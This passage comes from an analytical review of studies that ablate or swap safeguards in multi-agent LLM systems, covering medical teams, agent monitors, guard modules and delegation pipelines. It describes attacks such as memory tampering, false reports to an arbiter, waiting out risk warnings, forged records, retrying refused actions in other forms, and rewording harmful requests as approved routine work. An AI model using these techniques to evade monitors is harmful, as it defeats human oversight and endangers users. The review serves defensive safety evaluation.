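Lu and colleagues then replaced the models in three roles together, the specialists, the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer, because the original models seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little to accuracy. They report that this raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and preserved accuracy on MedQA. They also tried removing the three agents whose removal had seemed least harmful to ethics, but the ethics score fell by 4.6 points and accuracy fell modestly. They ranked agents separately for replacement and removal, so the three removed agents were not necessarily the three replaced ones.

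These changes appear to be percentages of the original score, judging by the underlying scores in the earlier version of the paper. The fall from 73.3% to 69.9% is 3.4 points, which is 4.6% of the original score. The gain from replacing three roles is 3.2 points, or 4.4%. The last row below is calculated by treating the reported 9.9% fall as a percentage of the original score too.

| Change to the team | Ethics score | Difference in points | Questions out of 200 |
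|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | | |
| One role replaced | 78.9% | +5.6 | +11 |
| Three roles replaced | 76.5% | +3.2 | +6 |
| One agent removed | 73.9% | +0.6 | +1 |
| Three agents removed, chosen by measured effect | 69.9% | −3.4 | −7 |
| Agents removed, chosen by token usage | about 66.0% | −7.3 | −15 |

The single model replaced was almost certainly the specialists', since the gain of 5.6 points matches the 0.06 reported for them. Also replacing the models for the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer erased nearly half of that gain. The three-role result is therefore weak evidence that all three original models were lowering the ethics score. An operator interested only in ethics would have done better to replace the specialists' model alone.

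The team did better on ethics when a different model filled the specialists' role, but that is no reason to remove the specialists, because they produce the diagnoses.

### Choosing agents by token usage

The audit includes the most direct test of whether usage shows which agents a team can spare. Lu and colleagues ranked the agents by the number of tokens each used in the intact team, removed them in that order, and compared the result with removal based on measured effects. Removing agents by usage lowered the ethics score by 9.9%, more than twice the 4.6% loss from removing them by measured effects.

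Token figures from the replacements show why usage is a poor guide here. Replacing the first role cut token use by 64.6%, and replacing all three cut the use of GPT-5-mini by 78.8%. If both figures count only GPT-5-mini's tokens, and the three roles are those named above, the team's usage divides roughly as follows:

- specialists: 65%
- triage doctor and reasoning reviewer together: 79% − 65% = 14%
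- lead physician and safety reviewer together: 100% − 79% = 21%

These shares are approximate, because a new model in one role can change how much the others write. But the specialists clearly used the most tokens, and giving them a different model improved the ethics score. The safety reviewer used at most about a fifth of the tokens, and changing its model did serious damage. Token usage did not indicate the size or direction of these effects.

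In the earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues report that removing up to three agents preserved accuracy on MedQA, and that ranking the agents gave little useful information there. They conclude that some agents are redundant for factual questions. GPT-5-mini may also be able to answer most of these questions without a team, in which case removing agents in almost any order would have preserved accuracy. In either case, a company that checked its cuts only against MedQA would have seen no problem with choosing them by token count.

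Lu and colleagues found a similar problem in MetaGPT, a team of five agents that work in sequence to write software. A product manager sets out the requirements, an architect turns them into a technical design, a project manager divides the work, an engineer writes the program and a tester checks it. Ranking these agents by token usage led to the mistaken removal of the architect. The test measured whether programs worked, so it supports the general point about usage but is not evidence about safety.

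The comparison in the medical team is only suggestive. The two removal orders differ by about 4 points, or 8 questions out of 200. The researchers also appear to have used the same 200 questions to rank the agents and to test the removals. If so, the measured ranking had an unfair advantage over the token ranking, because only the measured ranking could be fitted to chance features of those questions. A fairer test would rank the agents on half of the questions and test the removals on the other half, much as Lu and colleagues used separate tasks in their main experiments.

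### How firm the numbers are

The team's 93.3% accuracy on MedQA is an average over three runs of 100 questions, so a change of 0.010 amounts to about three answers in 300. The researchers set the specialists to produce varied opinions, so their replies vary from run to run, and a difference this small could easily disappear in a repeat.

Lu and colleagues describe a "near-complete reversal" between the accuracy and ethics rankings, but this main claim is weakened by accuracy scores that differ by only a question or two. A few changed answers could reorder the accuracy ranking. Lu and colleagues also first describe the specialists as contributing most to MedQA accuracy, then later list them among the roles that contribute little. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though both could fit if all the contributions are small. The audit gives good reason to think that an agent's effect on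 accuracy is uninformative about its effect on ethics, but much weaker reason to think that agents which help with one tend to harm the other.

The ethics result for the safety reviewer is stronger, though still uncertain. A fall of 0.08 is a net loss of 16 questions, and its reliability depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the specialists, a net gain of 12 from the same number of changed answers would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The researchers averaged several runs, which reduces random variation, but they also tested five roles and drew attention to the largest effects, which makes it more likely that some of those effects are due to chance.

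The reasoning reviewer's measured effect may help show how large this noise is. The reviewer works after the team has settled its answer, so it can affect only later cases, through the stored reasoning. Lu and colleagues filled the stores with experience from 600 consultation rounds in their main experiments. If the stores stayed fixed during the test, replacing the reviewer could not have changed any answer, and its measured effect would show how much the scores move by chance. If the stores kept growing, the order of the questions would matter, and the reviewer's effect might be larger in a longer test.

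### What a different substitute could change

The loss of 0.08 compares two models in the safety reviewer's role, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the reviewer, which could be larger or smaller. As an invented example, suppose the doctors answer 70% of the ethics questions correctly before review, GPT-5-mini's corrections raise this to 73.3%, and Qwen's lower it to 65.3%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Qwen then lowers accuracy by 8 points, while removing the reviewer lowers it by only 3.3. A bad reviewer can do more harm than an absent one because it acts last, so no other agent can undo its changes.

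A general difference in quality between the two models can't explain the results either, because putting Qwen in the specialists' role improved the team's ethics and putting it in the reviewer's role made them worse. Perhaps Qwen proposes more acceptable treatments but is worse at correcting other agents' work, or perhaps part of the pattern is chance. Testing a second substitute in both roles would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the audit is a reason to avoid this particular replacement, and an operator should test any other candidate for the reviewer's role before using it.

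### Ethics questions and unsafe advice

MedEthicsQA is only a proxy for safe conduct. It tests whether the team correctly answers questions about ethical problems, but a patient who asks for help with a headache may receive dangerous advice in a conversation that raises no ethical question.

*SafeMed-R1* (2026), a study of safety training for medical models, tests safety and ethics separately. A model could know the rules of consent thoroughly and still miss a fatal combination of drugs. The safety test includes unsafe doses, drugs that a patient should not take, harmful drug interactions, and emergency response. The ethics test includes informed consent, privacy, patients' autonomy, and end-of-life care. A third test uses prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

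The MDTeamGPT reviewer checks for both unsafe and unethical advice, but the audit mainly measured its effect on ethics. If the reviewer also catches many dangerous doses, it may be more important than its ethics score suggests, but it may also be poor at catching them. The specialists' result has the same limitation. A new model could improve their answers about consent while making their prescriptions worse, and neither MedQA nor MedEthicsQA would necessarily show it.

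A hospital deciding whether to change the reviewer's model would therefore need a third set of cases, in which the doctors' draft contains a known hazard such as a tenfold overdose. Staff could run each case with both models in the reviewer's role and count the hazards that reach the final advice. They should also set a separate limit for each measure. If they allowed a loss of one point in accuracy and none in ethics or hazards caught, the Qwen replacement for the safety reviewer would narrowly pass on accuracy but fail on ethics by 8 points. A single average would be less protective, because a gain from the specialists' new model could hide much of the reviewer's loss.

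## Removing safeguards one at a time and together

The medical audit changed the model behind a safety reviewer. Four other studies switched safeguards off entirely and measured how much more harm got through. Their results depend heavily on whether the test includes the cases a safeguard is meant to catch, and on whether another safeguard can still catch them.

### Losing one guard or several

In *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a set of guards that assess an agent's behaviour by its risk to the individual user. For example, advice to take a common painkiller may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone on blood thinners. The Input Guard scores a request against the user's profile and writes safety rules for it. The Plan Monitor checks the agent's plan against those rules and limits its tools, and the Response Guard checks the final answer and rewrites it if necessary.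 The researchers removed these three guards one at a time, and three language models judged the results by majority vote.

| Guard removed | Text and actions both safe | Helpful | Refusals clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Input Guard | 83.3% | 68.1% | 74.0% |
| Plan Monitor | 78.0% | 59.7% | 24.6% |
| Response Guard | 79.3% | 59.4% | 31.9% |

Wu, Guo and colleagues call the loss of the Input Guard the most severe, but removing the Plan Monitor lowered the overall safety score more. They report that removing one guard cut performance by 8% to 14%, which is consistent with the safety column, and that removing several guards cut it by 20% to 65%.

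The larger range is hard to interpret as evidence that the guards back each other up. If the guards did entirely separate work, removing two would lower safety by 20 to 25 points, and removing all three would lower it by 33, the sum of their separate losses. Only a loss well above those figures would point to backup. The ablation table lists only single removals, some of which lowered helpfulness or the clarity of refusals by 22 to 65 points. The range for several guards may therefore partly reflect which scores the researchers counted.

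### Reading a table of removals and threats

An average score also hides what each safeguard protects against. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, set each removal against each kind of attack. They tested LoopHarness, a safety system for an agent that works unattended through many rounds. Most agent safeguards start afresh each round, so they can miss an attack spread over several. LoopHarness carries its safety records forward in five modules:

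- The intake monitor decides which new work may enter.
- The memory guard looks for tampering with stored memory.
- The arbiter compares what the agent reports with what its tools did.
- The risk record keeps the warning score from earlier rounds.
- The governor blocks work or stops the run when a limit is reached.

These modules mostly follow fixed rules and are not agents, but a removal test works the same way on them. The researchers wrote one kind of attack for each of the five modules and ran each kind 200 times in simulation. The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows the share of harmless tasks completed.

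| Removed | Rejected work returns | Memory tampering | False report | Waiting out a warning | Repeating finished work | All attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five modules | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 96.9% |
| Intake monitor | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 19.6% | 97.0% |
| Memory guard | 0% | 96.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 19.3% | 96.9% |
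| Arbiter | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 19.6% | 97.0% |
| Risk record | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 96.9% |
| Governor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 38.8% | 96.9% |

The top two rows give the range for each attack. All five attacks nearly always work without the modules and almost never work with them. If an attack had failed even without protection, we could not use its column to judge any module.

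The row for a removed module shows what the system loses without it, and the column for an attack shows which modules the defence against it needs. Removing the module that matched an attack raised that attack's success rate by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. For most attacks, only one of the single removals leads to a high success rate, but the attack that waits out a warning succeeds 97% of the time if either the risk record or the governor is missing.

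Wu, Jia and colleagues had attributed that protection to the risk record, and their prediction about the other removals was wrong. The record only keeps a score, and the governor blocks work when the score is too high, so neither module protects against this attack alone. Giving each module full credit would count the same protection twice. The five single removals raise overall attack success by a total of 116 points, while removing everything raises it by only 97.5. The surplus of about 19 points comes almost entirely from the one attack that takes both modules to stop.

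A zero in such a table can mean that a module plays no part or that another module does the same job. Here, removing just one module returns each attack to nearly its unprotected rate, so the remaining modules can't be acting as backups. Removing a second module could add at most 3 points to any column.

The pattern is neat partly because the researchers aimed each attack at one module. They also ran the test only once, with one set of models. The overall column also depends on the mix of attacks. Each kind makes up a fifth of the test, so removing the arbiter adds 19.5 points. If false reports made up 1% of attacks, removing it would add about 1 point.

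In the same study, overall attack success stayed at 0.1% when the model doing the agent's work also served as the arbiter's checker, though completion of harmless tasks fell from 96.9% to 92.9%. The arbiter can still detect a false report using a fixed rule that needs no model. A pipeline study from September 2026 similarly found that protection depended on an independent policy check, not on signed tokens, which are digital proof of permission.

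The other replacement was a risk record whose score fades over time. It blocked every attack that waited one quiet round, but 97% of attacks that waited two quiet rounds succeeded. Testing only the one-round wait would have made it look as good as the original, permanent record. However, when an attacker did nothing except set off the permanent record's lasting warning, the intact system never finished all of a run's harmless work.

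### Review tiers that seldom run

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect. It inspects each add-on package before the agent first uses it. Fixed rules check every later action and pass unclear cases to a model for a single review. The hardest cases go to a reviewing agent that can read files and the session's history but can't change anything. The monitor also uses a separate memory to detect when the coding agent retries a refused action in another form.

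The researchers counted how often each part was triggered in 300 runs (60 cases with each of five reviewer models). In a separate comparison with one reviewer model, they also removed two of the parts.

| Part | Times triggered | Change tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8,310 | None | |
| Single model review | 1,036 | Reviewer model swapped | 11.1–17.2% |
| Reviewing agent | 114 | Reviewer model swapped | 11.1–17.2% |
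| First-use package review | 689 | Reviewer model swapped | 11.1–17.2% |
| First-use package review | 689 | Removed | 12.7% → 23.7% |
| Memory of refused actions | 483 | Removed | 12.7% → 19.3% |

The three rows for the swap describe a single experiment in which the same new model took over all three jobs at once. The reviewing agent handled only 1.4% of the events that reached the fixed rules, similar to the invented checker's 2% share of requests. But nobody removed the reviewing agent alone, so the study doesn't show how much it contributes.

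The results differed little between reviewer models. The best was 6 successful attacks in 54 cases and the worst was 10 in 58, a gap that could easily be chance. All five attack success rates were far below the 44.5% that the benchmark's developers had published for the same coding agent without protection. The small differences don't show that the reviews are unimportant, since several models may be good enough for the job. It is also possible that the fixed rules stop most of the attacks.

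The two removals are more direct evidence, but the numbers of successful attacks are small. The percentages correspond to a rise from 7 successful attacks to 14 without the package review, and to 11 without the memory. With fewer than 60 cases in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in eight, and as large as the second about one time in three.

The effect of removing the reviewing agent would depend on what the monitor did with actions awaiting review. ClawSentry holds these actions until they are cleared, so removing the agent might leave attack success unchanged and stop more legitimate work. In a system that let unreviewed actions through, removing it could increase successful attacks. A team should record this default before the test and measure completed work as well as harm.

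Detecting a threat also achieves little if nothing acts on the finding, as with the risk record and its governor. In another comparison, Wang, Wei and colleagues varied only what happened after the package review flagged a package. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when the monitor blocked the package and 24.6% of the time when it added a warning to the package's documentation.

### Safeguards that cover for each other

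In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested all eight combinations of three kinds of check. Local checks look inside an agent for planted instructions and for tool calls the user didn't intend. Message checks use a model to judge whether messages between agents fit their roles. Fixed checks use code to enforce permitted routes, message formats and capabilities. The table shows attack success for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra with the fixed checks left on.

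| Test | Nothing removed | Local checks removed | Message checks removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak (private data leaking from teams) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 22.8% |
| ACIArena (harmful instructions spreading between agents) | 11.0% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Agent Security Bench (misuse of tools by one agent) | 13.2% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 44.7% |
| OverThink (decoys that waste computation) | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
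| All six tests | 4.8% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 26.4% |

On AgentLeak, removing the local checks did not change leakage, so leave-one-out would score them at zero, as it did the invented company's two interchangeable checkers. Removing the message checks raised leakage by 6 points, and removing both raised it by 17.8 points, nearly three times the sum of the separate increases. The local checks therefore prevented about 12 points of leakage when the message checks were absent. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since AgentLeak has 666 attack cases and the margins of error are 2 to 3 points.

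The same two kinds of check don't back each other up on every test. On ACIArena the message checks provide almost all of the protection, and on OverThink the local checks do. An average across tests can hide a backup that matters a great deal for one kind of harm. Averaged across all six tests, the losses from removing each kind of check separately add up to 20.1 points, and removing both together loses 21.6, which would suggest hardly any overlap.

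Removing the fixed checks from the full system raised overall attack success by only 0.3 percentage points, from 4.8% to 5.1%. Kachuee and colleagues point out that many of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, which these checks are designed to allow. Two of the six tests also involve only one agent. The increase is therefore small partly because of the tests used, and an application with strict rules about who may contact whom might depend on the fixed checks much more.

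### Why ordinary requests miss a rare safeguard

A system can complete ordinary tasks as usual after a safeguard is removed. In the LoopHarness table, the share of harmless tasks completed stays between 96.9% and 97.0% whichever module is missing, so a team that tested only harmless tasks would have concluded that any one of the five modules was dispensable.

Even a representative sample of real requests can miss the loss if it is small. Without its checker, the invented pipeline releases 13 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, so a random request ends safely with a probability of 0.987. The chance that 100 random requests all end safely is:

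0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

More than a quarter of such tests would find nothing wrong. About 13% of samples this size would contain no requests of the kind that triggers the checker (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). One unsafe answer wouldn't be conclusive either, because the intact system occasionally releases one too. The team would need between 750 and 900 random requests for each version to have an 80% chance of clearly detecting a rise from 1 to 13 unsafe answers per 1,000.

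The effect is clear among the 20 requests that trigger the checker. If the intact system's one unsafe answer is among them, removing the checker raises the number of unsafe answers from 1 to 13, an increase of 60 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in only about 1 in 7,000 tests.

### Testing the triggering cases and weighting them

A result from triggering cases alone greatly overstates the effect on everyday service, where such cases are rare. To correct for this, weight it with the impact formula used for the invented pipeline, now including the term for untriggered requests:

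change in unsafe rate = r × e + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the trigger rate, e is the average effect when triggered, and u is the average change among untriggered requests. When u is zero, r × e gives the 12 additional unsafe answers per 1,000 requests that result from removing the checker.

The two factors can come from different data. The log of ordinary service gives r without anyone judging answers, while a test on deliberately gathered cases gives e. The team can then reserve reruns and judging for cases that give the safeguard something to act on.

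Both factors are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the product. When the margins are fairly small and the two estimates are independent, the relative margins combine approximately like this:

(margin of product / product)² ≈ (margin of r / r)² + (margin of e / e)²

Suppose the log shows 200 triggers in 10,000 requests, and removing the checker turns 60 of 100 triggering cases from safe to unsafe. The trigger rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of about 0.27 points, or 14% of its value. The effect is 60%, with a margin of about 10 points, or 16%. Multiplying the rate and the effect gives an estimate of 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, with a combined margin of about 21%, or 2.5 answers. The original test, with 20 triggers in 1,000 requests and 12 changed answers, gives the same estimate but a wider range of roughly 5 to 19.

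These margins account only for sampling error. The trigger rate can also change with the season, with a new group of customers, or because attackers send more hazardous requests, so calculating the result for several rates is safer. Past logs may be a very poor guide to the rate of deliberate attacks, so the effect per triggering case should appear beside any weighted total.

The gathered cases also need to resemble real ones. If staff write only the most blatant hazards, the checker may catch a larger share than it would in service, or the writer may refuse them without help. Past requests that triggered the rule are a better source when there are enough. Invented cases can fill the gaps, ideally with separate results for each source.

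Even if 300 untriggered requests show no added harm, u, the term for such requests, could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 980 untriggered requests would produce nearly 10 additional unsafe answers, almost as many as the checker prevents directly. Ruling out a rate above about 1 per 1,000 would take around 3,000 untriggered requests. Testing that many is worthwhile mainly when other agents know about the safeguard or share a memory with it.

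### When to remove pairs

A team can look for backups by testing the system with every safeguard switched off and comparing the added harm with the sum from removing each safeguard alone. On AgentLeak, removing each of the three kinds of check alone adds a total of about 5 points, but removing all three together adds 18. For LoopHarness, removing everything together adds less harm than the sum, because the risk record and governor depend on each other. A close match is less informative, since backups in one place can cancel out dependencies in another. The comparison should therefore cover each kind of harm separately.

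If there is a gap, the team needs to remove safeguards in pairs to find out where it comes from. Five safeguards have 10 pairs and ten have 45, but the team can start with pairs meant to catch the same harm. The log doesn't reliably show which safeguards overlap. A later safeguard may never intervene because an earlier one has already dealt with the problem, so its importance shows only when the earlier one is removed. If it then intervenes more often, that suggests it is replacing the earlier one but doesn't prove it. At Mukkaw Bay, for example, the snails multiplied after Paine removed the sea stars but didn't take over their role.

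Testing safeguards in pairs is also useful when a single fault could disable both. In ClawSentry's reviewer comparison, the same model handled the single review, the reviewing agent and the package review. An outage or a bad update could therefore weaken all three at once, and a test that removed only one would underestimate the damage. A plan to delete two safeguards is another reason to test them together.

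Joint tests need cases that both safeguards could catch, and a random sample of requests will rarely include them. If 2% of requests trigger one safeguard and 1% trigger another, independently, only 1 request in 5,000 triggers both. Staff would have to plant such cases or select them from a long log, then weight the result by how often they occur in normal use. That frequency will usually be much less certain than the rate for either safeguard alone.

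### Keeping removal tests out of live service

Removing the checker in the invented example from live service for 1,000 requests would expose customers to about 12 more unsafe answers, for a measurement the team could have made elsewhere. An agent with tools could also do something staff might be unable to undo, such as sending an email, transferring money or deleting records. Removing two safeguards together is riskier still, because the joint loss could be much larger than the separate losses suggest, which is what the test is meant to find out.

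These tests belong in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system with simulated tools and invented data. In live service, a harmful instruction could enter the agents' shared memory while a safeguard was off and continue to influence them after the safeguard was turned back on. A sandbox also lets a team restore the same starting state before testing each version. Wu, Jia and colleagues ran their attacks only in such simulators.

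MAS-Guard has a *shadow mode*, in which checks record the decision they would have made but let the message through. This is a reasonable way to try out a new check alongside the existing ones. But moving an existing check into shadow mode removes its protection, just as deleting it would.

The sandbox has to resemble the live system closely enough for e to carry over, with the same models, instructions and permissions, and the same default when a check is missing. The team can't measure the trigger rate in the sandbox, because staff choose the cases there. It has to get that rate from live logs, which it can collect with every safeguard still on.

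## Experiments on an agent's position, approval wording and a named safety lead

Researchers can also find out what a system's safety depends on without switching off a safeguard. Some have kept every agent running and changed only which position a bad model occupied, what one sentence told an agent about its work, or whether one agent was responsible for safety. Several of these changes altered the measured harm by more than 20 percentage points. Testing only whether each agent was well behaved would not have predicted these effects.

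### One unaligned model in each seat

*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training agents on separate machines, but an appendix reports a replacement experiment covering every position in two teams. Each team has four agents built from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One team is a chain, in which a solver answers the question, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider gives the final answer. The other is a hierarchy, in which three analyzers work separately and a synthesizer compares their analyses and gives the answer.

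The researchers then put an *unaligned* version of the same model, which had lost most of its tendency to refuse, in chosen positions without changing the instructions for each role. Each team received 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and a classifier judged whether the final answer was harmful.

| Team | Seats with the unaligned model | Attack success | Extra harmful answers |
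|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 17.6% | |
| Chain | Solver | 42.8% | +40 |
| Chain | Verifier | 19.5% | +3 |
| Chain | Corrector | 20.8% | +5 |
| Chain | Decider | 18.9% | +2 |
| Chain | Verifier and corrector | 22.0% | +7 |
| Chain | Verifier and decider | 25.2% | +12 |
| Chain | Verifier, corrector and decider | 40.9% | +37 |
| Chain | All four | 54.7% | +59 |
| Hierarchy | None | 19.5% | |
| Hierarchy | Analyzer 1 | 27.0% | +12 |
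| Hierarchy | Analyzer 2 | 22.6% | +5 |
| Hierarchy | Analyzer 3 | 25.8% | +10 |
| Hierarchy | Synthesizer | 52.8% | +53 |
| Hierarchy | All four | 73.0% | +85 |

The unaligned model is the same in every row. Working alone, it gave harmful answers to 73.0% of the requests, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary model. It added 2 harmful answers as the decider but 53 as the synthesizer. Usage does not reflect this difference, because each agent runs once per request and so makes a quarter of its team's calls.

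There is also no simple rule about which end of a team to protect. The most damaging position to corrupt was first in the chain and last in the hierarchy. The medical team's safety reviewer could do particular harm because it acted last, but the decider also acts last, and corrupting it made almost no difference. The roles' instructions may explain part of this. The solver writes a complete answer, and the verifier's instructions cover mistakes in method, algebra, units, rounding and format, but not whether the answer is dangerous.

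The three later seats in the chain also seem to back each other up. Corrupting them one at a time added 10 harmful answers in total, but corrupting all three together added 37. In the hierarchy, corrupting the four seats one at a time added 80 in total, close to the 85 added by corrupting the whole team, so there is little sign of backup.

Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and they caution against ranking seats whose results differ by a few points. The jumps for the solver and the synthesizer are much too large to be chance. Corrupting the solver also raised attack success by 14 to 32 points in chains of two to seven agents, and corrupting the synthesizer raised it by 23 to 28 points in hierarchies of three to eight. The researchers didn't test the other seats at those sizes, so another seat could do the most damage there.

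### A weak reader under a strong orchestrator

Operators rarely install an unaligned model on purpose, but they often assign reading and searching to a cheap model. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this arrangement in two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional facts. For each one, they stored a record among other files and added a forgery that contradicted it. A careful reader could catch the forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line found on every genuine record.

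The table shows how many of the 180 facts a system got wrong because of the forgery. The single annotation is a note, signed by a supposed senior archivist, saying that earlier readers had misread the record.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weak model reads | Strong model relies on weak reader | Strong model relies on equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
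| Codex, single annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |

In Claude Code, the strong model was Claude Opus 5 and the weak one was Claude Haiku 4.5. The damage came from using the weaker model for the only agent that read the evidence. When the reader was equally strong, the team made almost no errors, so delegation itself was not the cause.

The paper's title overstates its results. In all three rows, a team's error rate was between those of its two models, and with five forged documents the team made little more than half as many mistakes as the weak reader alone. Where the reader alone failed on 22 facts and the team failed on 20, only 5 of those facts were the same, compared with about 2 expected by chance. The reader had got the team's other 15 right when working alone. Testing the weak reader alone therefore gave a good estimate of how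 often this team would fail, but a poor indication of which facts it would get wrong.

The weak reader was so important partly because the orchestrator couldn't open the files itself. Wang and Mannby had removed its file tools to force Claude Code to delegate. When the same orchestrator could open the files, it made one mistake in 180.

The team's error rate also varied with what the reader passed on. In the test with five forged documents, the strong model noticed the missing reference details every time it opened the files itself, but the weak reader's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. The team got 21 of those 96 facts wrong (22%), compared with 54 of the other 84 (64%). This is a correlation, and harder cases could have produced both worse reports and worse answers. In the test with the single annotation, the corresponding error rates were 7% and 13%, a difference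 that could easily be chance.

The label on a message can change whether models accept it. In a separate comparison, models accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

### Telling an agent that the work has approval

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, studied pipelines in which a planner writes steps and an executor carries them out. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios covering data theft, unauthorised access, misuse of computing resources, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage. Each scenario had a plain version and a version reworded as routine work. For example, giving an outsider administrator rights became processing an access ticket. The executors were four small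 models, all well behind today's best. GPT-4o-mini planned for the Claude executor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned for the other three.

In some conditions, the executor's instructions included the sentence "The planner has validated and approved the following task." The table shows how often a judging model found that the executor complied with the harmful aim, over three runs of each scenario. The agents had no real tools, so complying could mean giving detailed instructions.

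| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Rewritten request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's response to the rewritten request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| The same, with approval wording | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |
| Planner's response to the plain request, with approval wording | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |

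The third and fourth rows show the effect of the approval wording. Compliance rose by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, barely changed for GPT, and fell by 17 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is stronger for pipelines that used the same model as both planner and executor. In those, the approval wording raised compliance by 18 points for Gemini, 21 for DeepSeek and 23 for GPT, all significant after the correction, while Claude's rate fell by 6. A claim of approval therefore probably makes some pairs of models less safe, but the effect isn't general. The approved version also called the model an executor agent and told it to carry out each step as specified, so the sentence claiming approval may not account for the whole effect.

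A further test compared three wordings of the executor's instructions, all with rewritten requests that had gone through the planner.

| Instructions to the executor | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has validated the task | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Process the instructions | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Evaluate the task independently | 13.3% | 23.3% |

Adding an instruction to evaluate the task independently cut compliance by 47 points for GPT and 37 for DeepSeek. Removing the claim of approval without adding this instruction raised GPT's compliance and lowered DeepSeek's by much less, so the instruction was the useful change.

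These figures are rough. GPT's rate with approval wording was 43.3% in the main experiment and 60.0% in this one, although the conditions appear to be the same, so differences of 10 or 15 points between wordings mean little. Two other judging models counted considerably fewer answers as compliance. But a fall from 60% to 13% is large enough to take seriously. Before adopting the stricter wording, an operator should test it on many harmless tasks.

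Under the approval wording, GPT and DeepSeek complied at the same rate, so replacing one with the other would not have changed safety. Changing that wording would have improved safety a great deal with either model. The choice of model can still matter, since Claude complied with only 8.9% of the approved requests in the main experiment, though with a different planner.

GPT's results also show how a single comparison can hide a load-bearing agent. Rewriting the request raised compliance by 21 points, and passing it through the planner lowered compliance by 23. Comparing only the plain direct request with the rewritten request in the full pipeline would miss both effects, because GPT complied in 43.3% of cases either way. The planner seems to have lowered compliance mainly by refusing. In a set of runs with plain requests, GPT complied in 6.3% of cases after the planner refused and in 78.6%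 after it produced steps. The second figure doesn't prove that planning makes a request more dangerous, because the planner had probably already refused the most blatant requests.

### Naming one agent to look after safety

A team can also become less safe because nobody has the job of checking the work as a whole. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the same model working alone. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and ethical concerns left out of those pieces tended to disappear. Reviewers often approved the work after only running the existing tests. The gap nearly closed with the newer Opus 4.5 in two of three settings, and the GPT models tested showed no general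 gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this gap and tried to close it. In their main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000, but no program can do both on the test data. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and the safety score is the share of those 28 that the program treats.

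The basic team has a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager gives each coder one module, and the coders can't message each other. This team's safety score was lower than a single agent's by about 59 points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then changed how the team worked without changing the models. They usually ran each version about 30 times per model. The table shows the average gain over the basic team across all five models. In the second task, a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Its safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

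| Change | Sepsis score, points | News score, points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished system and told to fix problems in any module. In the sepsis task, this gained about 7 of the 28 patients, slightly more than replacing the whole team with one agent did. The safety document set out the system's safety requirements. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder.

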